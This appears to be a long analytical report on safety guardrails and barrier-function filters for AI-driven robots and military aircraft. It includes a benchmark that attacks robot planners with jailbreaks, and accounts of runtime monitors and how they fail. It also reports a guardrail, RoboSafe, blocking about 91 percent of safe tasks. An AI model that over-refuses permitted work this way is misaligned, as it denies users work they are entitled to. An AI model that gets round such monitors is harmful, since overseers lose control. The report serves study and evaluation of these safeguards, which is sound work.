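*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) is the first systematic comparison of these guardrails. Five of the six researchers work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and one at Renmin University of China in Beijing. None of them helped build any of the guardrails they tested.

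They most likely tested the Beihang system. Their overview table gives RoboSafe a different preprint number from the Beihang paper's, but this is most likely a mistake, because their reference list has the Beihang paper's full title and names Le Wang as the first of ten authors. The list also cites a workshop on spatial reasoning at the machine learning conference ICLR, where Le Wang (2026) gave a talk on RoboSafe in April. Their description of the program also matches the Beihang system.

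The team connected each guardrail in turn to the same simulated robot in AI2-THOR and gave the robot 300 safe and 300 unsafe instructions from *SafeAgentBench*. The team combined the unsafe instructions with five kinds of jailbreak. For some tasks, a program compared the final state of the room with the expected one. For the rest, GPT-4o judged whether the robot had done what the instruction asked.

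Besides RoboSafe and RoboGuard, the test included AgentSpec, which applies human-written rules, and MADRA, in which several AI agents debate whether an instruction is risky. The other two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, are models trained to recognize unsafe content. Wang and colleagues ran four versions of each of these models, and the table gives the one that reads only the text of the instruction before planning begins. The results in the table use GPT-4o as the planner.

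| Guardrail | Unsafe episodes that ended in harm | Total time, compared with no guardrail | Guardrail's own time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.74% | 1 | 0 seconds |
| AgentSpec | 35.55% | 1.03 | 0.00 seconds |
| RoboGuard | 23.85% | 2.77 | 7.59 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20.10% | about 1 | under 1 second |
| EMBGuard | 19.72% | 0.96 | under 1 second |
| MADRA | 13.41% | 2.67 | 9.72 seconds |
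| RoboSafe | 5.75% | 4.45 | 22.81 seconds |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it also interfered with safe tasks far more than any other guardrail, stopping 91 percent of safe instructions. The robot completed 64.77 percent of safe tasks without a guardrail, 63.76 percent with AgentSpec, the weakest defense, and 11.33 percent with RoboSafe, which Wang and colleagues call "practically unusable".

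The delays are also much longer than the Beihang team's figures imply. RoboSafe's own processing took nearly 23 seconds per safe task, because it reasons about every small action. The tasks took more than four times as long in total as they did without a guardrail, even though RoboSafe cut most of them short.

RoboGuard halved the rate of harm, but it had prevented nearly all harm in its inventors' tests. It was not designed for these tasks. Its original rules concern people, privacy and hazardous places, whereas many tasks in *SafeAgentBench* involve damage to objects, such as pouring water on a laptop.

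RoboGuard's bypass rate is hard to reconcile with its effect on harm. Wang and colleagues define the bypass rate as the share of unsafe episodes in which a guardrail never intervenes. RoboGuard's was 82.05 percent, so it intervened in about 18 percent of the episodes. Harm fell by about 24 percentage points, which is more than those interventions alone can explain. The team attributes the drop to RoboGuard's ability to send plans back for revision. The team may have counted an episode as a bypass if RoboGuard rejected the first plan but accepted a revised one.

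### Blocking harm or blocking everything

A better measure of a guardrail's accuracy is how much more often it intervenes on dangerous instructions than on safe ones. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe intervened in 92.76 percent of the unsafe episodes and 91 percent of the safe ones. It hardly distinguished between them in this test, and most of its apparent success at preventing harm came from intervening in nearly every episode.

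The pattern was similar when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Chinese planner, DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows how often the same versions of each guardrail intervened. Without a guardrail, 41.91 percent of the unsafe episodes ended in harm.

| Guardrail | Intervened on unsafe instructions | Intervened on safe instructions | Unsafe episodes that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 20.14% | 3.68% | 31.56% |
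| MADRA | 52.09% | 5.67% | 24.60% |
| RoboGuard | 7.33% | 3.34% | 23.70% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 59.69% | 2.68% | 17.69% |
| EMBGuard | 67.94% | 18.06% | 17.47% |
| RoboSafe | 77.46% | 74.92% | 15.07% |

Llama Guard, which is not designed specifically for robots, separated harmful instructions from safe ones most clearly. It let through only slightly more harm than RoboSafe and stopped fewer than 3 percent of the safe instructions. The change of planner also affected some guardrails much more than others. MADRA was the second-best defense with GPT-4o but only average with DeepSeek. RoboSafe and RoboGuard became even slower relative to the unguarded robot, taking about 20 and 15 times as long in total.

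Wang and colleagues also combined their measurements into a ranking, with Llama Guard first and RoboSafe last. They weighted two measures of defense, two of usefulness and one of speed equally, and the order depends on that choice. A nuclear plant might accept more false alarms than a delivery company would to prevent one accident, but few buyers would want a robot that completes only one safe task in nine.

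Llama Guard and EMBGuard each stopped less harm, but blocked fewer safe tasks, when they were also given the robot's camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen makes a dangerous instruction look more innocent.

### Why the two RoboSafe results differ

The Beihang team reported that its planners completed 89 percent of safe tasks with RoboSafe, but the figure in the Hong Kong comparison was 11 percent. Both tests used GPT-4o as the planner and drew tasks from the same collection. If anything, that collection should have favored RoboSafe, whose first lessons came from it.

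Part of the gap between the two studies is unrelated to the guardrail. Without one, the Beihang planners completed 96 percent of the safe tasks and the Hong Kong planner completed 65 percent, so the robots or the scoring must have differed. But adding a guardrail also lowered the completion rate by 7 percentage points in one study and 53 in the other.

Both teams also tested AgentSpec. In the Beihang tests, it reduced harm by about a fifth and lowered task completion by five points. In the Hong Kong tests, it reduced harm by about a quarter and lowered task completion by one point. Both teams found that AgentSpec reduced harm only modestly and interfered little with tasks, which suggests that their disagreement is specific to RoboSafe rather than a result of general differences between the tests.

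The Hong Kong team's setup of RoboSafe could be responsible. The Beihang team promised to release its code once a conference accepted the paper, but the Hong Kong team does not say whether it used that code or wrote its own version. It also does not say which model did RoboSafe's reasoning, although the Beihang team had found that the choice affected the results. A different description of the scene could also make the automatically written tests raise false alarms.

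A hospital or an army that bought such a guardrail would, like the Hong Kong team, be attaching it to a robot that its inventors had never seen. The independent result is therefore the better guide to what would happen, though the comparison does not prove that the Beihang figures are wrong. The abstract of *RoboSafe* on the ICLR website still claims near-original performance. This holds for the three planners that the Beihang team tested, but it should not be taken as a general property of the software.

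### From kitchens to open ground

None of these experiments took place in anything like military conditions. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), safety tests for embodied agents remain concentrated in household simulators. Research on defenses also rarely uses real robots. In their survey of attacks and defenses, Liu and colleagues list RoboSafe and a similar program, SafeGate, as tested both in simulation and on a real robot, but several others, including PROTEA and LogicGuard, as tested only in simulation.

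Household simulators let researchers repeat the same dangerous situation hundreds of times without hurting anyone, and they can expose basic faults. If a guardrail cannot tell watering a plant from watering a laptop in a tidy virtual kitchen, there is little reason to trust it in a forest. Success in simulation is much weaker evidence than failure, because the simulator supplies information that a field robot would have to work out for itself. In the Hong Kong tests, for example, RoboSafe could check its rules against the simulator's own record of where every object was.

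A robot outdoors has to identify objects through rain, dust and darkness, and an enemy may be trying to deceive it. *HomeGuard* (2026), which presents a rival guardrail, argues that systems based on rules and logic struggle even in real homes, because there are too many objects and the descriptions of them are unreliable. RoboGuard's maps of an office park are the closest these experiments come to open ground, and the RoboGuard paper warns that the guardrail would fail if its map were badly compromised.

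Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a guardrail may share the blind spots of the planner it supervises if both run on similar models. RoboGuard's tests used GPT-4o for both jobs. The Beihang team used models from two companies, which is probably better, though Kim and colleagues point out that models from different sources can still share training data.

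Delay also matters more outdoors. A household robot can usually stand still while a guardrail runs. In the 7.59 seconds that RoboGuard took per safe task, a vehicle moving at walking pace would cover about ten meters, and a drone much more. A field robot may also lose its connection to the data center where a large model runs.

Stopping is not always safe, either. Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A strict rule about hot objects near children would make it freeze, when it would do better to slow down and go around the child. They want the guardrails that judge a robot's plans to work with a separate controller that adjusts its movements. In the robot arm test, RoboSafe left the arm holding the knife, which was good enough on a laboratory bench. A vehicle that froze while carrying a wounded soldier across a road could cause the harm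 its guardrail was supposed to prevent.

An army would also define "harm" differently. RoboGuard's inventors count secretly watching a person and finding an object to use as a weapon as harmful, but an army might order a robot to do either. The software's owner can choose its rules. For a simulated disaster response, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule and told the robot not to obstruct the rescuers, and RoboGuard worked about as well as before. A military user could replace the rules just as easily. Whether a robot that then refused fewer orders would be less aligned depends on whose intentions it is supposed to follow.

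## Safety filters with mathematical guarantees, from theory to military flight tests

RoboSafe and RoboGuard check what a robot plans to do, while a safety filter acts on its movements. The filter is a controller that changes commands only as much as needed to keep the machine in a mathematically defined safe region. If the filter's description of the machine and its surroundings is accurate, engineers can prove that the machine will never leave this region, whichever AI model gives the commands. The US Air Force has funded much work on safety filters, including tests on a fighter jet.

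### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Software that the Air Force had introduced in 2014 then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. Kerianne Hobbs, the lead author, then worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In runtime assurance, an untrusted "primary" controller sends each command to a simpler monitor, which passes it on, alters it or replaces it. The primary controller can be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, so they can update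 the primary controller without repeating the proof.

Safety filters matter because nobody knows how to verify a large neural network to aviation standards, under which regulators want strict evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues cautions that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

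Some monitors switch to a fixed backup maneuver when they predict danger, as in the F-16 rescue. A satellite does the same when it enters "safe mode", turning its solar panels toward the Sun and waiting for instructions. Switching is simple, but it interrupts the mission. A safety filter instead looks for a safe command close to the original.

### The control barrier condition

Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that measures how far a machine is from breaking a rule. Here x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed. The machine obeys the rule as long as h(x) ≥ 0, and h(x) = 0 marks the edge of the safe region.

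Checking only whether h(x) is still positive would be too late, because a robot could reach the edge at full speed. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast h may shrink:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, *u* is the command and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may shrink quickly. At the edge, the right-hand side is zero, so h may not shrink at all. If h always shrinks as fast as permitted, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. Any other permitted commands keep h at or above this curve, which proves that the machine stays in the safe region.

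The filter then solves a small optimization problem many times a second:

u_safe = the *u* that minimizes ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

In other words, it sends the permitted command nearest to the one that the primary controller proposed.

Suppose that a robot must stay at least 1 meter from a person who is standing still. If *d* is the distance between them in meters, then h = d − 1. When the robot approaches at speed *v*, the distance shrinks at the same speed, so ḣ = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −α(d − 1), or:

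v ≤ α(d − 1)

With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 × 2 = 1 meter per second when it is 3 meters away. At 1.4 meters, it may approach at up to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 meters per second, and at 1 meter it must stop approaching. If the AI model's command at 1.4 meters is to move at 0.6 meters per second toward the person and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A command to approach at 0.1 meters per second would pass unchanged.

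A larger α lets the robot go faster but requires stronger brakes. With α = 2, it could approach at 4 meters per second from 3 meters away, but would then have to brake about as hard as a car in an emergency stop.

The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly, but a drone cannot, because its motors control acceleration. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) explains that engineers therefore need a "high-order" version of the condition, since acceleration appears only after they differentiate h twice. They define a second quantity, ψ = ḣ + αh, and apply the same kind of limit to it: ψ̇ ≥ −βψ, where β is another positive number. In the example, a robot 3 meters away and approaching at 1 meter per second has ψ = −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so it must already be braking by at least 0.5 meters per second squared.

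### From a bystander to an armed drone

To keep an armed drone inside its assigned area, an engineer can define h as the drone's distance from the boundary. With the same α, the drone may fly toward the boundary at up to 50 meters per second when it is 100 meters away and at up to 10 when 20 meters away. The formula is the same whether or not the drone carries weapons.

A fixed-wing drone is harder to control this way because it cannot stop in midair. The AFRL tutorial gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and traveling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no command can prevent the crash. The safe region must therefore exclude such states, which for a fixed-wing aircraft means checking that it still has room to turn. One method continuously simulates an escape maneuver and counts the aircraft as safe only if the whole maneuver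 stays within the limits.

### What the proof does not cover

The proof depends on an accurate model of the world. Suppose the person in the example is walking toward the robot at 0.5 meters per second, but the filter's model assumes people stand still. When they are 1.4 meters apart, the robot should back away at 0.3 meters per second, but the filter lets it advance at 0.2, and within about 0.7 seconds they are less than a meter apart. Hobbs and colleagues state in their tutorial that safety guarantees become invalid when a real machine differs significantly from its model. Engineers can allow for errors of a known size by adding a margin, but this makes the machine more cautious all the time.

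Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the robot's sensor overstates every distance by 30 centimeters, the robot will stop 70 centimeters from the person, even though the filter worked as designed. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) of the University of Manchester describe a separate safety program they wrote for a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The program stops the robot when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimeters. The researchers verified the program by checking all its possible behaviors but explicitly excluded the processing of sensor data, so their proof does not cover an obstacle that the laser scanner misses.

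A filter also does not guard against harms that its designers left out of h. The robot could stay a meter away from the person and still knock a shelf onto them. Kim and colleagues give the example of handing someone a knife, where the danger depends on context as well as distance and speed. An armed drone could stay inside its assigned area and still strike the wrong building there.

Finally, two rules can conflict. If the robot is in a narrow corridor and people approach from both ends, there may be no command that keeps it a meter from both. The engineers have to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

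### The Air Force Research Laboratory's satellites

AFRL has applied these methods mainly to aircraft and satellites. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes its three-year STARS program, which concerned a hypothetical mission in which small satellites inspect another spacecraft. Neural networks steered the satellites, and a runtime monitor enforced 14 constraints at once. The satellites had to avoid collisions, slow down as they approached, keep sensitive instruments away from the Sun and save enough power. The team enforced most constraints with barrier functions, but used switching for some that it could not express in this form, such as a limit on total fuel.

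The team also worked with researchers at Stanford to verify a neural network directly. They proved, for movement in two dimensions, that a docking network would always reach its target from anywhere in a limited area and would never hit it too fast. The STARS paper acknowledges that such methods still work only for small networks and simple motion. This limitation is the main argument for using a filter.

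A human supervisor remains in charge of the filter. In a prototype of the control screen, operators can rank the constraints, change their values and turn them off. This is useful when a rule does not suit the mission, but the guarantee then covers only the rules left on.

Turning off a filter may be riskier than it seems, because a neural network can come to depend on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), some with a filter and some without. The team, which included an AFRL researcher, then tested each controller with and without the filter on simulated tasks, such as docking one spacecraft with another.

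In one version of the two-dimensional docking task, controllers trained with a filter succeeded in 92 percent of trials with the filter on and 34 percent with it off. The filter had corrected their mistakes during training, so they had not learned to avoid them. Subtracting points whenever the filter intervened narrowed the gap, with success rates of 73 percent with the filter and 46 percent without it. In three dimensions, the same penalty seemed to remove the dependence on the filter, as controllers succeeded in 89 percent of trials with it and 92 percent without it.

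Across all the experiments, the most reliable training method used no filter and penalized the controller for breaking a rule. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but not on a real spacecraft. The results also varied greatly with the random numbers used to start each training run, so two controllers with the same design could differ in whether they needed the filter.

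A controller based on the STARS work has since flown in orbit on a satellite the size of a shoebox. Most of the test team works at the Aerospace Corporation, which runs a federally funded research center for military space programs, and one member works at AFRL. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team first ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the satellite's type of processor and eight with more of its hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of steering commands.

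In orbit, the neural network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun moved too close to the target, the network turned the sensor away. After about 1,250 seconds it no longer met the pointing requirement, but it still kept the required angle from the Sun. A separate program that predicts the network's performance, using the flight data, had shown a decline from about 900 seconds. The flight is evidence that careful testing on the ground can predict how a neural network behaves in space. It provides little evidence of how well the runtime filter works, because the team left those results to a later paper.

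### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

A safety filter needs accurate information about the robot's surroundings, which in many robots comes from a neural network that interprets camera images. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program looked for ways to assure the safety of such systems before and during use. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), teams tested their methods on a small aircraft, an off-road military vehicle and an underwater vehicle. When something obscured the aircraft's camera, the safety software stopped the aircraft on the ground until it could continue. DARPA's account gives no success rates.

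One project did publish figures. Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its right wing. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested it in a flight simulator with different weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline and then had to stay there. It succeeded in only 55 percent of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1 percent.

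The researchers, from two University of California campuses and Boeing, then looked for the causes. The network did badly in dim early-morning light and where another runway crossed the first. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow caused errors, which disappeared when the team turned off shadows in the simulator. When the team replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position, the steering program passed every test it had failed before, which showed that all the failures came from perception.

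The team retrained the network on the same number of images, taken from a wider range of conditions. The best version met the rule in 83 percent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 percent, but it still could not handle the intersection. This large improvement came from finding and correcting faults rather than from a filter, and a system that breaks the rule in about one run out of six is far from ready for an airport. The result also shows that a proof about the steering program alone would have given little assurance of safety.

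### Two sets of tests on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the Air Force has modified to test new flight software. In some experiments, AI flew the jet and human pilots could intervene, while in others a human flew with a safety filter that could intervene.

The AI flights were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in early December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights by September 2023. Kohler's Air Force announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), says the jet fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Johns Hopkins University and Lockheed Martin were among the partners.

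Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI agents, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). They could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to take over. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall joined another flight, in which AI agents responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reported that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

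The 21 flights are weaker evidence than the Air Force suggested when it concluded that the program had proved machine learning can be safe in flight. Pilots never took over, but even if every flight had tested the same software, that record would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with pilots having to take over on up to 13 percent of flights. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the program, so the flights did not test one fixed system.

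The Air Force also refused to disclose who won the dogfights, as AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* noted. The Air Force's announcement omits the number of dogfights, how often the AI came close to breaking a flight rule, and whether automatic safety software corrected it. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the AI flew safely by itself or had help.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called Guardrails, which the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded. The four researchers work at three American universities and at 3Laws, a company that Singletary co-founded to commercialize such filters. They completed 14 test scenarios in five flights with the Air Force's Test Pilot School between September 9 and 20, 2024.

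Guardrails continuously predicts what would happen if the jet began a level 180-degree turn. Its safety measure, h, is the smallest margin that the jet would have during this turn. Finding the nearest safe command would take too much computation for a model of a jet, so Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_turn, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

When the margin is large, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. As h approaches zero, λ approaches 1 and the turn takes over. The constant β determines how early this happens.

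In one test, the pilot deliberately tried to climb above the 22,700-foot limit and then descend below the 18,700-foot limit, but Guardrails kept the jet between them. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward a forbidden area, while Guardrails held the jet parallel to the boundary.

Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 scenarios, but the flights also showed the theory's limits. Guardrails was supposed to keep the force on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, but the jet went outside this range by fractions of a g. The filter's commands were within the limits, but the real controls responded in more complicated ways than its model assumed. The model also treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as control alternated between the pilot and the filter, and Guardrails sometimes intervened earlier than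 necessary.

| | AI dogfighting tests | Guardrails tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2022 to September 2023 | September 2024 |
| Flights | 21 | 5 |
| In control | Machine-learning agents | A human pilot |
| Safety backup | Pilots who could disconnect the AI | Software that blended in a turn |
| Reported result | No pilot took over | All 14 scenarios completed, with slight g-force overshoots |
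| Not disclosed | Who won the dogfights | Exact design of the turn controller |

Guardrails can in principle supervise an AI pilot, but these tests did not cover this. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) simulated it, with a neural network flying a model of the X-62A toward another aircraft and a barrier filter that had to steer it away. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzed the hazards of a proposed flight in which a neural network would control a wingman aircraft, with both a runtime monitor and a safety pilot. A simulation and a plan are much weaker evidence than a flight. The X-62A may not be the best aircraft for further flight tests, since *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as too expensive and slow for the Air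 Force's plan to deliver more than a thousand autonomous aircraft. A follow-on program, VENOM, is due to use ordinary F-16s.

### The comparison with China

It is unclear whether any of China's defense-affiliated universities has published a comparable flight test. Singletary and colleagues believe theirs was the first use of a barrier-based controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft, and they describe earlier barrier studies on fixed-wing aircraft as limited to theory and simulation. Their account makes an earlier Chinese publication on a full-size jet unlikely, but it does not rule out work on small drones, papers the team missed or secret tests.

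Beihang's RoboSafe provides no mathematical guarantee about movement, so it is not a fair comparison. A useful Chinese counterpart would have to report what the Guardrails paper reports: the simplifications in its model, who or what controlled the machine, and how far the machine exceeded its limits. Until someone makes that comparison, the X-62A tests show what one American team can do but do not show that the United States is ahead. Engineers in both countries can read the main theory in open journals.

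### Filters for robots that run on VLAs

The filters on the X-62A and the STARS satellites use precise measurements of position and speed. A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA) may have only camera images and a spoken instruction, so its developers need a way to turn the images into distances that a filter can use. Since late 2025, several teams have worked on this problem, mostly with robot arms.

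*VLSA* (2025) introduced a safety layer that developers can attach to an existing VLA. The layer adjusts the model's movements to avoid collisions without changing the model itself. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides the filter with the VLA's own attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of its input it relies on most, so developers don't need to add a separate vision system. However, if the model overlooks a hand in the picture, the filter could be misled too.

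A filter that checks only the gripper's position could let the elbow hit someone, so each part of the arm needs its own distance limit. *VLPSA* (2026) is intended to protect the robot's whole body, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) applies limits to several segments of the arm when the hazards are moving. The second is closer to a real workplace, where people move around instead of standing still as in the worked example.

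A filter can also push the arm off its intended path and into a position that never occurred in the VLA's training, where the model may be unable to continue the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes training on more diverse demonstrations so that the model can handle a filter's corrections. Hamilton and colleagues found a different problem, in which controllers relied too much on the filter, but both problems suggest that developers should test a model and its filter together.

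The hardest cases are harms that engineers can't easily describe with distances. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) addresses one of them, a robot arm that spills the contents of a bag. Without a filter, the arm always lifted and spilled the bag. A simple switching filter reduced the lifting but also stopped the arm from moving the bag far along the table. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate how close the robot was to a spill, and used this estimate as the barrier function to allow smoother corrections. One version could evaluate thousands of possible movements in 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough for continuous control.

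A learned barrier function covers dangers that nobody could write as a formula, but it weakens the guarantee. The barrier condition can keep the robot on the safe side of the boundary the network has learned, but only experiments can show whether the bag spills on that side.

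## What funding calls, military writing and purchases reveal

Research papers explain how a guardrail or a safety filter works, but rarely why an army would want one. Funding calls and military journals are better evidence of purpose, and purchase records show who has acquired which robots. However, a funding call shows only what an agency intended to pay for, a committee list shows only that institutions had official contact, and a sales record shows only that a machine was sold. Evidence that an army has adopted a safety method would have to identify both the method and the military system that uses it.

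### DARPA's SAFRON call

In *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, DARPA invited ideas on how far anyone can assure that robots running on foundation models "will behave only as directed and intended". DARPA issued the call in early October 2024, according to *Wanted* (2024), a trade press report in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

Older autonomous robots do narrow tasks in conditions their engineers chose. A robot with a foundation model can attempt unfamiliar orders in unfamiliar places. DARPA argued that existing assurance methods were inadequate for such robots. Programs that verify neural networks do not scale to models this large, alignment training is not robust enough, and no method covers the variety of situations in an open environment. The models also hallucinate, reason with false confidence and are vulnerable to jailbreaks.

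As an example of what could go wrong, DARPA says a hallucinating robot "could fail to execute a critical task". The call doesn't mention bystanders, civilians or weapons. It is five pages long, so the omission doesn't show that the agency was indifferent to them, but the stated goal is a robot that does what its operator wants.

The call covers robots of any type, which could include both a hospital delivery robot and an armed vehicle. DARPA was most interested in robots that take instructions in ordinary language, work in unstructured environments or keep using the model to make decisions as they move.

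Proposers had to describe the assurance they hoped to give and every assumption behind it. The assurance could be a probability, such as that a robot with an accurate map will enter a forbidden area on fewer than one mission in ten thousand. DARPA especially wanted methods that needed little extra human supervision, which would presumably let one soldier direct more robots. Purely theoretical work was eligible, as were negative results, such as a proof that for every robot of a certain kind there is some short instruction that makes it misbehave.

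Each award was worth between $100,000 and $300,000 and paid for about one person's work for up to a year, with at most $10,000 for equipment, materials and other direct costs. That might pay for a proof or a prototype, but not a weapon. Recipients had to send DARPA monthly updates and a final report that included their failures, along with data and source code where needed. The call did not require them to publish, and they could not charge publication costs to the award.

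DARPA's program page lists the topic as active but names no recipients or results. At least one result is public, though: the RoboGuard paper credits SAFRON with part of its funding. RoboGuard fits the call well, since its guarantee rests on a clearly stated assumption. The credit shows that a military agency helped pay for a published safety method, but not that any military robot uses it.

DARPA also supports related work through grants to individuals. Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon won a DARPA Young Faculty Award for research on helping embodied AI make more reliable decisions in varied environments (Lindahl, 2025). Possible uses include ground vehicles that navigate by camera and robot arms that handle sensitive materials. The awards fund research related to national security, but the university's announcement is not evidence that the military uses her work.

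### What Chinese military authors want humanoids for

No Chinese counterpart to the SAFRON call seems to be public. The best evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants from robots comes from its researchers' articles and its purchase notices. In a September 2026 Reuters investigation, Baptista drew on more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other records and found that military work on humanoids had gained momentum in 2025 and 2026.

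The most specific plan came from a test center of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Xi'an. In an August 2025 paper, its researchers modeled an attack on an occupied building. Two assault teams shared six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, and cleared the building room by room alongside soldiers. The researchers expected the equipment to be available within five to ten years. They did not specify the robots' weapons, their rules of engagement or what the robots should do if they met a civilian, which are decisions a guardrail would have to check.

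Other authors make a more general case for humanoid robots. Defense One's *China’s military aims to harness the coming ‘ChatGPT for robotics’* (2025) quotes Wang Yonghua of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's top research institute, who argues that a human shape suits a robot to the complex tasks people now do. NUDT researchers add that wars increasingly take place in towns, industrial zones and farms, which are built for people. A writer in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, suggests using humanoids as decoys to draw enemy fire. Writers for the China Association for Science and Technology concede that a single humanoid would be a weak attacker but think large groups would be much more effective.

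Some of the proposed jobs do not involve fighting. In June 2025, NUDT announced a student contest with one event in which robots would have to slip behind enemy lines, map an area and find targets, and another in which they would check identities and patrol military bases.

NUDT and the Academy of Military Science belong to the armed forces, so these articles are good evidence of military interest. They are weaker evidence of policy, since an author who recommends a weapon may have no authority to buy it. Wang himself wrote in November 2025 that humanoids had unsolved problems with movement, perception and intelligence, and Baptista found no evidence that any operational PLA unit had an armed humanoid.

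The purchase notices show more directly what the PLA is trying to acquire. In May 2025, the PLA invited bids to supply one humanoid robot, with installation and training. Four months later, a notice with an NUDT contact address was for a system for humanoid perception and dexterous manipulation. Reuters could not establish whether either tender led to a purchase. In June 2026, the PLA budgeted about $300,000, as much as the largest SAFRON award, for a system to collect and label camera, radar and motion data for humanoids. None of the three notices was for a safety system, as far as the sparse descriptions show.

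### Rogue robots and unlawful killing

Chinese military authors worry about many of the same AI faults that DARPA does. According to Defense One, writers in *PLA Daily* have complained that AI does not understand what it is doing and confidently invents information. They also fear hacking and corrupted training data, and one imagined humanoids that "suddenly turn their guns on their own people". Defenses against jailbreaks or forged inputs would help prevent such a loss of control.

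In July 2025, *PLA Daily* raised a separate concern about danger to people on the other side. Dang's *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters* reports an analysis in which the newspaper warned that combat robots could cause "indiscriminate killings" and called for ethical and legal research. A *PLA Daily* article from the same month, possibly the same analysis, discussed how a robot might get permission to fire at a living target that a human had verified. Baptista reports that the article also foresaw humanoids moving from support roles into "primary combat". The newspaper thus treated legal research as part of developing armed humanoids rather than as a reason to give them up.

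China's defense ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should remain under human control. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, was responding to reports that the Pentagon had asked American companies for unrestricted access to their AI systems, according to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*. The statement was therefore partly a criticism of a rival, and it does not explain how the PLA would test whether a person is really in control. The US military requires legal review and realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and appropriate human judgment over the use of force. China may have similar internal rules that it has not published.

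Arms makers have simpler ways to keep a person involved. Norinco, a state-owned arms company, offers a remote-control system for Fuxi, its full-size humanoid, so the robot doesn't have to make every decision itself. Kharon reported in 2026 that state television said the PLA's "Robot Wolf", a four-legged combat robot, can identify and aim at targets by itself, but a human makes the final decision to strike. Neither description includes test results.

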